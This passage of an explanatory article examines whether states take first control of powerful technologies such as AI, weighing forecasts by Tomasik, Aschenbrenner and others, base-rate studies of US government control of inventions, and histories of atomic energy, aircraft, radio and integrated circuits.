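# Do governments get control of powerful technology first, and does state control make it safer?

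## Why would governments be expected to control powerful technology first?

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that a state, and probably its armed forces, will take control of any technology that can shift the military balance before anyone else can make full use of it. The usual model is the atomic bomb, which the US government built in secret during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project. People who apply this view to AI expect states to decide what happens to the systems that matter most, even though companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the strongest systems today.

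If the forecast is right, government officials and military officers will decide how much to test those systems and what to use them for. Much of the current argument about company policy would then be aimed at people who won't make those decisions.

### Basic terms

A *dual-use technology* has both civilian and military uses or, more loosely, both beneficial and harmful ones. Uranium enrichment is the standard example, because the same process produces fuel for power stations and material for bombs. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, has many uses and spreads through the whole economy. It usually starts out crude, with a lot of room to improve. A technology can be both general-purpose and dual-use. Electricity is dual-use in the strict sense because missile factories run on it, yet no state guards it the way states guard enriched uranium. Much of the disagreement about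 who will control AI is about whether AI is more like enriched uranium or electricity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore do many kinds of task. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a model can be general without being near the frontier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for frontier AI, because the boundary moves as the technology improves. A state that seized today's frontier models would therefore soon fall behind the frontier unless it also controlled the development of new ones.

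Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which analyzes what would follow if the US government took direct control of AGI development, defines it slightly more strictly, as covering "all cognitive areas". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human.

Most of today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training consists largely of adjusting those strengths until the model makes fewer mistakes. The resulting numbers are the *model weights*. They matter for control because they can be stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model, given enough computers, without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others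 keep them and sell access over the internet. A firm that keeps its weights can cut off a customer, but once weights are published, neither the firm nor its government can recall the copies.

### Building, using and controlling

People tend to confuse building a technology first, using it first, and controlling it first. *First control* means making at least half of the important decisions about a technology's development and use when it first works.

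A government can be the first to control a technology that others built and used first. Suppose a small instrument firm invents a sensor that can spot large objects deep under water from an aeroplane, and rents the first dozen to a tuna fleet. The navy wants to find other submarines and hide its own, so it signs a contract under which an admiral must approve every sale, research paper and design change. If the navy signed before the sensor worked, it had first control, even though the firm built the sensor and the fishermen used it before the navy did. If the navy signed two years later, the firm had first control and the navy took over afterwards.

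Ordinary regulation does not meet this threshold. A safety agency that requires a firm to add a warning light makes one decision and leaves nearly all the others to the firm. A joint venture does meet it if the state has at least half the decision-making power.

A government that is bad at building software may still be able to control it. Seth Herd makes this point about AI in a short forum post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). "Governments don't have to make AGI to control AGI," Herd writes, because they have a monopoly on force. Herd thinks a formal takeover is unlikely and unnecessary, since a few armed officials could visit the company and tell it that the government wants a part in every important decision.

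### Tomasik's argument

Brian Tomasik made an early version of this argument about AI in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013, last revised February 2016). He argued that because AI threatens national security, the militaries of powerful countries will not let private research continue indefinitely unless they are very naive. He expected that the armed forces would eventually confiscate the work of a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military already had a secret lead.

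He also thought parts of the US government were technically competent. He considered the government as a whole "fairly slow and incompetent" with computers, but made exceptions for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which already funded a lot of public AI research. He cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as signs that the government makes technical breakthroughs "when it really tries".

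That last phrase makes the claim hard to test, because anyone can put a failed project down to a lack of trying. Three famous successes are also not a count. They show that the US government can do such things, and leave open how often it does them first. (A rough base rate, meaning the share of comparable past cases, puts US government control of important inventions at about 28 per cent; the next section examines that figure.)

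Tomasik's prediction also shifts somewhat. He asked whether governments would *build* AI first, but confiscation is a way to control technology that someone else has built. He concluded more loosely that governments would ultimately control AI development, "or at least partner closely with Google", but Google could still make most of the decisions in a close partnership. "Not indefinitely" also sets no date, and a military that takes control five years after the technology works would end private control without having had control first.

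For support, he quoted a 2015 blog post by Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI. The post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Altman proposed that companies should periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but should not have to reveal their methods. Altman added in parentheses that governments, once serious about the matter, "are likely to out-resource any private company".

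Tomasik took this as agreement that governments would probably dominate AI development in the long run, but Altman had claimed less than that. His parenthetical remark was about money and staff, and it depended on governments becoming serious. He gave no argument for it. Elsewhere in the post, he guessed that the first such system would come from a group of very smart people with a lot of resources, and that US companies would probably be involved in some way.

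### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the case for first control by a state needs all of the following.

1. The technology gives decisive power to whoever holds it. This is false if the benefits arrive through thousands of separate products that rivals can also buy or copy, so that no single holder gets far ahead.
2. The state notices in time, which means before the technology works and before copies of it are beyond recall. This is false if progress comes in one jump, if the developers hide, or if officials hear the news and shrug. The first convincing alarm might also be a finished system, at a point when the methods, the chips and comparable models are already in many hands.
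3. The state can either build the technology or seize it. This is false only if both routes fail. Government engineers would have to be unable to match the private ones, and the people, machines and weights would have to be out of reach of the police, or of little use after a raid because the researchers had quit.
4. The state is willing to do so. This is false if officials think that buying the product is enough, if law or public opinion ties their hands, or if they fear that a takeover would slow the work down and let a foreign rival win.

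Since all four premises must hold, the conclusion is less likely than any one of them. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and the premises depend on one another. A more decisive technology is harder to overlook and gives governments a stronger motive to take it, so someone who is nearly certain of decisive power could reasonably rate the other three premises much higher than 80 per cent.

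Tomasik listed three ways in which private AI research might escape.

The first is a sudden leap in capability before anyone realises it is coming. Herd doubts this will happen, because he expects people who work in national security to notice the signs that politicians miss.

Another possibility is that private developers stay underground for long enough to avoid government control. Tomasik thought this would become less likely as government surveillance improved. The hardware needed to train large models now also makes hiding harder, to some extent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training a large model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. But the same report describes techniques that weaken this obstacle, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or spreading the work over several data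 centres. It also notes that outsiders know little about the systems that AI companies use only internally. A publicly known company can therefore keep its best model secret without going underground.

Finally, the developers could move to a safe-haven country where nobody could take the project from them, even if governments knew about it. Tomasik suspected that other countries would close such a haven, much as they try to suppress terrorism. Herd argues that moving abroad only changes which government will use force against the company.

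None of these exceptions concerns the first premise, that AI would be decisive, or the last, that a state which understood this would act. Tomasik more or less took both for granted.

The willingness is less obvious than it looks, and his own essay contains an example. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. The question arose whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that they would not, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Fear of a rival is normally given as the reason why a state would take over, and it could equally persuade a state to leave a fast-moving company alone. (What such arms races do to safety is a matter for a later section.)

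Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a blunter version of the argument in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that a later section recounts. In a passage quoted by John Gruber (2026), he argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy that company. Robert Wiblin, who disagrees with Thompson's conclusion about Anthropic, summarises the reasoning this way: if AI is as powerful as Anthropic's chief executive says, then any company building it is building a power base that could rival the US military. The argument doesn't depend on whether governments are good with computers, but it does depend on AI being comparable to nuclear weapons. Thompson makes that comparison conditionally, "to the extent that" AI is on that level.

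### A government project by 2027 or 2028

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He insisted that he was mainly predicting what would happen, although he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

He described a government that would take notice slowly and then act fast. Each generation of models would shock more people. At some point there would be a frightening demonstration, perhaps of an AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own, or it would emerge that China had infiltrated the leading American laboratories. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington would turn sombre, and officials would begin to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Then a core team of a few hundred researchers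 would move to a secure site, Congress would pay for an enormous computing cluster, and the leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily.

He had two precedents in mind, Covid and the atomic bomb. In the spring of 2020, the US government went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income on it. Einstein's letter warning of an atomic bomb reached the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and it came months late. In March 1941 the British concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but a US committee ignored the finding for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, more than two years after the letter.

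Aschenbrenner tells this story to show that a government can start late and still take charge. Starting late worked for the bomb because nobody else was close to finishing one. If a company had been a year from success in 1939, the same delay would have kept the government from getting control first. Aschenbrenner concedes that the open question is when the state steps in, and he worries that it might do so only at the very end, after the secrets and the weights have been stolen.

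He argues that a state would want such a project mainly for security. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect its weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Adequate protection would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and physical defences that only a government can supply. He also argues that society will not let a company's chief executive own a superintelligence, just as it would not let one own a nuclear arsenal. And he doubts that competing start-ups would slow down for safety when they needed to.

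The project need not be nationalisation, the transfer of a company into state ownership. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between laboratories, cloud providers and the government. He remarks that this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. (Soft nationalisation, or state control through contracts, rules and pressure without ownership, has its own section further on.)

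The idea gained some support in Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which itself argues for deeper government involvement, reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought building AGI might be better as a government project. He added, "It doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*), though the dates Aschenbrenner gave have not yet passed.

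### The state as a customer

People who hold the opposing view accept nearly all of Aschenbrenner's picture of the technology but deny that a government project follows from it. They grant that AI may well become immensely powerful and essential to every army, as electricity did. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity, and a country without it would lose any modern war. Yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private inventors and firms developed most of it, private firms still supply much of it, and the armed forces buy it as ordinary customers. People who hold this view say much the same of steel and explosives. They conclude that the state is normally a customer for a general-purpose technology, and often not the largest one.

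Their explanation is that a state can keep its military secrets without owning everything that goes into a weapon. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with plenty of both cannot build one without the blueprints and the engineers who know how to use them. So the government leaves the early steps of production open and guards the last few. This is far cheaper than taking over whole industries, and it lets the military benefit from improvements that civilian buyers have paid for. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees nearly the whole chain, from the fissile material to the finished bomb.

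Whether the Pentagon needs to control a general AI model itself depends on how much work it takes to make the model useful in war. If the model first needs secret data, special software and knowledge of military operations, the Pentagon can buy it on the open market and keep only those additions secret. It already guards that kind of material well.

Supporters of Aschenbrenner's forecast reply that this argument misidentifies what is scarce. A few engineers, including a rival's, can write the software around a model in months. A rival cannot easily reproduce the giant computing cluster or the model trained on it. Those would be AI's equivalent of uranium enrichment, the hard step that a state can watch and restrict. If a stolen copy of the weights gives a foreign army most of what it needs, guarding the last few steps protects very little. Aschenbrenner grants that AGI will be dual-use but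 puts it in a category "more like nukes than the internet", and expects civilian applications to flourish after the initial danger has passed.

The two positions are closer than they sound on one point, the comparison with Boeing. Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it develops and sells civilian jets freely. If AI companies had a similar relationship with the government, Aschenbrenner could say that the state controlled the technology that mattered, and his opponents could say that the Pentagon was buying a product. Which of them was right would depend on whether the government or the companies decided what the laboratories trained next, who could use it and when it was released.

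A government's small share of purchases also doesn't settle who would win a confrontation with a supplier. A state can be a minor customer for years and still refuse to let a supplier dictate terms. Thompson has made both points. Stratechery's digest *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, from the same month as his remarks on nuclear weapons, lists his piece on why government is not the primary customer for technology companies.

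## How often has the US government controlled important inventions first?

Tomasik gives three examples of government breakthroughs, but a fair count also needs the inventions that somebody else controlled first. A researcher who posts as Luise on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to make such a count in *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* (2024). She estimates that the US government was the first to control about 28 per cent of the important inventions on her list.

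She called the work exploratory and warned against using 28 per cent as a forecast for AGI, since it leaves out everything particular to AI and to today's government. The base rate's usefulness as a starting point depends on some fairly small decisions about what to count.

### How Luise counted

Bill Anderson-Samways compiled the original list in 2023 but did not publish it. He wanted technologies that resemble AGI in at least one respect, and drew on three categories: general-purpose technologies, dual-use technologies, and ambitious technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field had set out to develop. Luise made some changes, and the resulting list has 27.5 cases, dated from 1886 to 2023.

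Her threshold for control was half of the important decisions, as in the definition of first control, and she applied it to the moment immediately before the technology first succeeded. The government can meet this threshold in a joint project with another country, and it doesn't need to own all the patents.

Luise then scored each case between 0 and 1. The automobile (1886) and the laser (1960) scored 0. The first synthetic virus, a poliovirus made in 2002, scored 1, and the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010) scored 0. The electronic computer, which she dated to 1943, scored 0.33 because several actors developed it under different arrangements and she gave the US government only part of the credit. The scores add up to 7.7 out of 27.5, or 28 per cent.

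The US government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 inventions in the study, and its own employees completed most of these. Government employees completed 6.04, or 22 per cent of all the inventions, and contractors completed the other 1.67, or 6 per cent. The study also uses the figure of 22 per cent for the contractors' share of the 7.7 inventions that the government controlled.

That last finding depends heavily on how Luise classified people's affiliations. She counted everyone on the Manhattan Project as working for the government, whatever other affiliations they had, but counted the University of Pennsylvania team that built ENIAC, an early computer, as academics under a military contract. She says she made these decisions quickly. Treating the Manhattan Project as a partnership between the state, universities and firms would lower the share attributed to government employees.

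### War, cost and time

Luise found that the government controlled 35 per cent of the wartime inventions and 19 per cent of the others. She counted the two world wars and the Cold War as wartime, but left out conflicts such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan because they threatened the country less.

This comparison is partly between historical periods, because the wartime group runs roughly from the start of the First World War to the end of the Cold War, and the peacetime group covers everything before and after. Luise acknowledged that something else about those decades might explain the difference. She still thought war was the best explanation, because many of the government's wartime inventions were obviously connected to the conflict.

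She counted an invention as expensive if its final developer spent a share of the economy at the time that would equal more than a billion dollars today. The government controlled 38 per cent of the expensive inventions and 24 per cent of the cheaper ones. She expected a gap like this, because few private developers can afford such projects and war drives much of the costliest research.

When she plotted the cases in groups of three, the government's share peaked around 1945 but showed no obvious downward trend over time. People often suspect a decline because the Manhattan and Apollo programmes seem to have no equivalent today.

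Luise also checked the US share of research and development (R&D) spending. A 2022 report by the Congressional Research Service put the US share of the world total at 69 per cent in 1960 and 31 per cent in 2020, but she traced the 69 per cent to an older diagram that covered only the G7 countries. Her own estimate, based on seven of the ten largest economies in each period, fell from 52 per cent in 1961 to 39 per cent in 2020. These figures are weak evidence about government control because they include private spending, even on products such as new ice cream flavours, and she did not examine how much of American innovation the government controlled.

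Luise also adjusted the base rate for AGI. For a scenario in which the United States and China spend the next ten years in a cold war, she used the 35 per cent rate for those years and a mixture of the two rates (23.8 per cent) afterwards. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave AGI a 56 per cent chance of arriving within the ten years, so the result was 0.56 × 35 + 0.44 × 23.8, or about 30 per cent. A peaceful decade gave about 20 per cent. Separately, she counted each expensive invention three times, because AI is expensive too, and got 31 per cent.

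### How much can 27.5 cases show?

Luise gave no margin of error, but her totals are enough to work one out. Suppose her cases were a random sample from a larger pool of important inventions. The Wilson method, a standard formula for shares in small samples, gives this 95 per cent interval for the share in the whole pool:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.28), n is the number of cases (27.5), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is 0.307 ± 0.159, or about 15 to 47 per cent. The same method gives wider intervals for the smaller groups. None of the intervals in this table comes from Luise.

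| Group | Controlled by the US government | All cases | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inventions | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% | 15–47% |
| War or cold war | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% | 16–59% |
| Peace | 2.33 | 12 | 19% | 6–48% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 3 | 8 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Cheaper projects | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% | 10–46% |

The war and cost comparisons are therefore very weak evidence. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in the share of inventions the government controlled first runs from 17 percentage points higher in peace to 48 points higher in war. For cost, it runs from 25 points higher for cheap projects to 52 points higher for expensive ones. If the government had controlled two of the expensive inventions first instead of three, the share would have been 25 per cent, almost the same as for cheap ones.

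War may well matter a great deal. The good reasons to expect this come from knowing how particular projects began, and the percentages add little evidence.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The cases aren't a random sample, and the formula is designed for cases that are each a clear yes or no, whereas Luise had to make judgement calls and sometimes split the credit. Luise's adjusted figures of 20, 30 and 31 per cent all fall well inside the interval for the unadjusted figure.

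### Disputed scores

A commenter on the post called the data "sketchy" and objected to two of the zeros. The aeroplane scored 0, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the US government during the Second World War. Decoding the human genome also scored 0, although the US government had started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project.

Luise replied that nearly all the scores were Anderson-Samways's and that he had given reasons for each. He treated the Wright brothers as the inventors of the aeroplane, and they had no government affiliation at the time. She accepted that the scores were imperfect but thought they were reasonable on average. She did not separately defend the score for the genome.

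The aeroplane score looks right under the study's definition, since wartime contracts came decades after the first flight. The objection to the genome score is stronger. If the commenter's description of the project is accurate, a score of 0 is hard to reconcile with a test based on who made at least half of the important decisions.

Each full case is worth 3.6 percentage points. Giving the government full credit for the genome raises the total from 28 to 32 per cent. Adding the aeroplane raises it to 35 per cent, and full credit for the computer brings it to 38. Removing the credit for the synthetic virus from the original total lowers it to 24 per cent. No single score is decisive, but someone who consistently favoured the state could add ten points with reasonable scores.

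The commenter also found the list arbitrary. It has an entry as broad as "nanotechnology" and another as narrow as using protein design to extend the range of hosts a virus can infect. It includes the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity or quantum mechanics. Luise shared the concern and said many important inventions were missing, mostly for lack of time. She had herself pointed out that the list left out CRISPR gene editing and the F-35 fighter.

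The commenter then argued that if the Wright brothers' invention determines who controlled aircraft first, academics' invention of neural networks determines the answer for AI, and no later government project could change it. The commenter took this as proof that this was the wrong way to think about government control. Luise replied that nobody knows which step will be crucial for AGI. It might be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale, or a new combination of existing methods. She therefore thought it reasonable to use cases scored at different stages. Ideally, someone would score government control at each stage of each technology and give more weight to the stages most likely to matter for AGI.

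Her defence that the scores are fine on average works only if the errors go in both directions. Dating inventions to their earliest working version would skew the scores in one direction, because early versions are often cheap enough for individuals to build in a workshop, while governments tend to get involved once the technology is expensive and useful. If AGI comes from enormous training runs, a list based on early versions would probably understate the chance of government control.

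### What the 28 per cent leaves out

Someone who predicts that governments will *eventually* take over powerful technology, as Tomasik did, can accept every score in the study. It gives the aeroplane 0 for the moment of invention and has no column for what happened later. Nor does it record governments losing control. The synthetic virus keeps its full point however many private laboratories learned the method afterwards. A count of eventual control could come out higher or lower than 28 per cent. (The next section follows several technologies, including aircraft, the bomb and cryptography, through these later stages.)

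The study also covers only the US government. A weapon that another country's army controlled from the first day would score 0, even though it would support the general claim that states get control of powerful technology first. Anderson-Samways's original version also counted allied governments, and Luise narrowed it to the United States.

But the inventions come from all over the world. The automobile counts as one that the US government failed to control, although it was developed outside the United States. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so a more useful number for AI would be the share of *American* inventions that the US government controlled.

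### A higher count by Anderson-Samways

Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney later published a count much closer to that in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025). They checked whether a project led by the US government had developed each of 35 American technologies. They took their lists from other people's work, which limited their freedom to choose convenient examples, and removed anything developed abroad or jointly with other countries. This excluded electricity, railways, the automobile and the Human Genome Project, which Luise had scored as 0.

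| Type of technology | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| Projects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% |

Four of the five shares are well above 28 per cent. Dropping the foreign inventions probably explains much of the difference, but the definition changed too. Anderson-Samways and Delaney required the government to decide whether and when development started and stopped, and to acquire the result. They call this stringent, and in some ways it is, but a project would still count if a contractor made all the day-to-day decisions and kept a copy of the product. The same project might not count under Luise's definition. It is hard to tell which definition produces higher numbers overall.

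The choice of comparison affects the estimate more than any individual score does. Someone who thinks of AGI as a megaproject would start at 78 per cent, while someone who thinks of it as the next AI model would start at 23. The megaproject figure is somewhat suspect because few organisations other than governments can spend that much on one thing. The AI figure is also weak, because most of those models were far too cheap and too unthreatening for a government to want control of them. An online tool that accompanied the data gave 59 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 21 to 88, when all five categories were weighted equally.

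Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed this data to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy in a three-hour workshop. They asked who would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming this happened in the United States by the end of 2035. To count as government-led, a project had to meet the same two conditions as the historical cases.

The average answer was 34 per cent, with forecasters averaging 28 per cent and policy experts 40. Participants also gave uncertainty ranges, which averaged 11 to 61 per cent. Eight of the eleven said the historical data had made them raise their estimates, but mostly only slightly, and participants' first estimates closely predicted their final ones.

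The participants' reasons are more informative than their average forecast. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought the technology might arrive before a slow-moving government had carried out a plan. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire the system after someone else had built it. This would count as private development in the forecast, even if officials took over every important decision a week later.

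The participants also split the 34 per cent among five routes. They gave 14 per cent to a government-led consortium of several laboratories, 9 per cent to a single willing contractor, 4 per cent to a government laboratory, 4 per cent to nationalising a company partway through the project, and 3 per cent to legally compelling a company to do the work.

One participant pointed out that the historical data had no examples of nationalisation. Tomasik's scenario, in which the military confiscates a company's work, therefore has no precedent among these 35 cases, at least during development. When the US government led a project, it usually organised a consortium or signed a contract.

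### Surveys of AGI projects

A more direct approach is to list everyone who is trying to build AGI and see which of them have links to a government. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did this when the field was much smaller, identifying 45 projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) raised the number to 72, in 37 countries according to the institute's page *Artificial Intelligence*. Some of that increase came from better searching, which found many projects that the earlier survey had missed.

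Both surveys are mainly of historical interest, since they predate the chatbots that turned AGI into a race between very large companies. They also looked at military ties, which are much weaker than control. A university group with a grant from a military agency may still choose its own methods and publish what it likes.

Baum and his colleagues used only openly published information and described their totals as lower bounds. This works well for studying companies and universities, which usually want people to know about their work, but it would not have found a classified government project or the secret military lead that Tomasik thought possible.

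## How did states gain, miss or lose control in past cases?

Luise's scores stop at the moment an invention first works. The histories of atomic energy, the aeroplane, radio, the integrated circuit and public-key cryptography show some of what happens afterwards. These are famous cases with very different outcomes, so they are not a sound basis for another base rate. They are more useful for working out why states keep control of some technologies for decades and never gain control of others.

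### Atomic energy

The science behind the atomic bomb was public. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and physicists in Europe and the United States quickly saw that this might make a weapon possible. The US Army built the bomb. Its engineers set up the Manhattan District in June 1942 and constructed a system of laboratories and three new cities, according to the economist Vernon Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). The Army was also the first to use the bomb, against Japan in August 1945. The US government therefore controlled the bomb from the start.

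After the war, Americans argued about which part of the state should control atomic energy. The May-Johnson Bill provided for military oversight, and many of the scientists who had made the bomb became political activists in the debate, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress chose a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Army's whole programme.

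The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all special nuclear material (roughly, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need), including any produced later. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, calls this a government monopoly. According to the text in NSA's *New Laws*, the Act also revoked patents on inventions that were useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons, and promised the owners compensation.

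The US monopoly on the bomb lasted until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The government's monopoly on nuclear technology within the country lasted until 1954. A new law that year let companies own reactors and use nuclear fuel, although the Commission kept legal title to the fuel until 1964, as *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* notes. *Atomic Energy Acts*, a reference article, explains that the Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August 1953 had made extreme secrecy pointless and allies more valuable. The Republicans, who held most of the seats on the congressional committee responsible, had also always favoured private ownership.

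The government also kept shaping the industry it had opened up. In 1950 the Navy had decided to develop a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as coolant, for its first nuclear submarine. Ruttan traces the early power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, directly to that decision, and light-water reactors became the commercial standard. Nuclear weapons have stayed in state hands.

### The aeroplane

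Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle company in Ohio, built the first successful aeroplane and flew it on 17 December 1903. The War Department had backed Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, with a $50,000 grant, but his machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights' flight.

For several years, only the Wright brothers flew their aeroplane. In January 1905 they offered it to the US government through their congressman, Robert Nevin. In their letter, which Dayton History Books reproduces, they proposed either to supply machines at a contract price or to hand over everything they had learned, with a licence to use their patents. The second option would have let the government build and fly aeroplanes on its own.

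Nevin had planned to deliver the letter to the Secretary of War in person, but Nevin was away, and his staff forwarded it without a covering note. The Army board that received it was unreceptive to inventors because Congress was already investigating Langley's crash, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane*. The board replied that the machine did not seem to have reached "the stage of practical operation", as quoted in the same magazine's *The First Airplane Offer*. This case contradicts the premise that a state will notice a powerful technology in time, since the inventors had written to the government about their machine.

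Accepting the offer would have given the Army a large head start but probably not first control, because the letter did not mention the brothers refusing other customers. Another government might have asked for more control. The engineer Octave Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, warned that if the brothers dealt with Britain, its war department would probably want them in its service, insist on absolute secrecy and forbid patents. But the British would not buy a machine they had not seen fly. In December 1905 a French syndicate agreed to pay $200,000 for an aeroplane for the French military, but the deal later lapsed. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* records that the Wrights had insisted on a clause leaving them free to keep negotiating with Washington.

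The US Army accepted its first aeroplane on 2 August 1909, more than five and a half years after the first flight. (Ruttan dates the purchase to 1907.) The Army never controlled the technology, but it became a very important customer and sponsor. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government research body, tested and improved every American aeroplane that saw service in the Second World War.

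After the Second World War, an Air Force contract for a tanker aircraft let Boeing pay for developing the 707 airliner. In 1965 Boeing lost a competition with Lockheed to design a large military transport, then used its design as the starting point for the 747 airliner. It could not have done this if the Air Force had controlled the company's important decisions.

### Radio

Private inventors and companies built radio, above all the company that Guglielmo Marconi's backers founded in London in 1897. Shipping companies and navies were among the first users. The US Navy had its own radio system early on, after a board appointed by President Theodore Roosevelt recommended in 1904 that the Navy run most government radio and that commercial stations face significant restrictions. The recommendations never became law, but the Naval Submarine League says the Navy in effect adopted them. Commercial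 radio stayed private, and American Marconi, whose owners and managers were largely British, dominated it from 1912.

The Navy gained control of American radio when the United States entered the First World War. On 6 April 1917, the day Congress declared war on Germany, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the government to take over the radio stations that naval communication required. The Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, oversaw the seizure or closure of stations around the country. The Navy then began buying the stations it had seized. Eventually, the government owned practically every shore station on American territory except Marconi's high-power transoceanic ones, according to Radio Broadcast, a 1920s magazine.

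Daniels wanted to make government ownership permanent, but Congress shelved the bill. According to TWICE, Republicans at a congressional hearing questioned him and his radio chief, Stanford Hooper, until both tacitly admitted that government control would stifle technical progress. American Marconi opposed the bill, and amateur radio operators flooded the committee with letters. Congress also told the Navy, which had been slow to report its purchases, to give the stations back. The takeover had lasted just under three years.

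The Navy had more success with a narrower aim, keeping long-distance radio out of foreign hands. General Electric owned the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful transmitter, and the British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, reports an offer of more than $3 million for 24 alternators, and later another $1 million for development costs. Hooper warned Daniels, and the Navy opposed the sale. The government also put heavy pressure on American Marconi to sell its operations to an American owner. General Electric broke off its talks with the British and in 1919 founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi.

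Macmillan's *Early Regulation of Wireless/Radio* presents RCA as a government-approved private monopoly. The Navy had influenced who owned American radio, but RCA's managers would decide what to build and sell.

### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one small piece of silicon, so nobody has to wire them together by hand. Jack Kilby made a crude one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce and his colleagues at Fairchild Semiconductor soon found a way to manufacture them. Both companies were private, but their field already depended heavily on the military. By 1953 the Army was paying for about half the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and in 1960 defence buyers accounted for almost 80 per cent of all semiconductor sales.

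Government programmes were the first large users of integrated circuits. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Both took a considerable risk on a new technology, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). Fairchild shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo in 1964 alone. *History of Computer Communications* lists the federal government's purchases by year.

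| Year | Bought by the federal government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Between 1963 and 1968, the government went from being almost the only customer to a minority customer, even though its purchases rose every year. Its share fell because sales to everyone else grew from about $1 million to $197 million.

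The government had only partial control even while it was buying nearly all the integrated circuits. It could set the specifications for what it bought, and a young firm with one customer will listen to that customer. But the companies had invented the device, owned the patents and could look for other buyers. Noyce wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that some of the new technology came directly from military-funded research, but much more came from research that companies paid for themselves, motivated by the military market.

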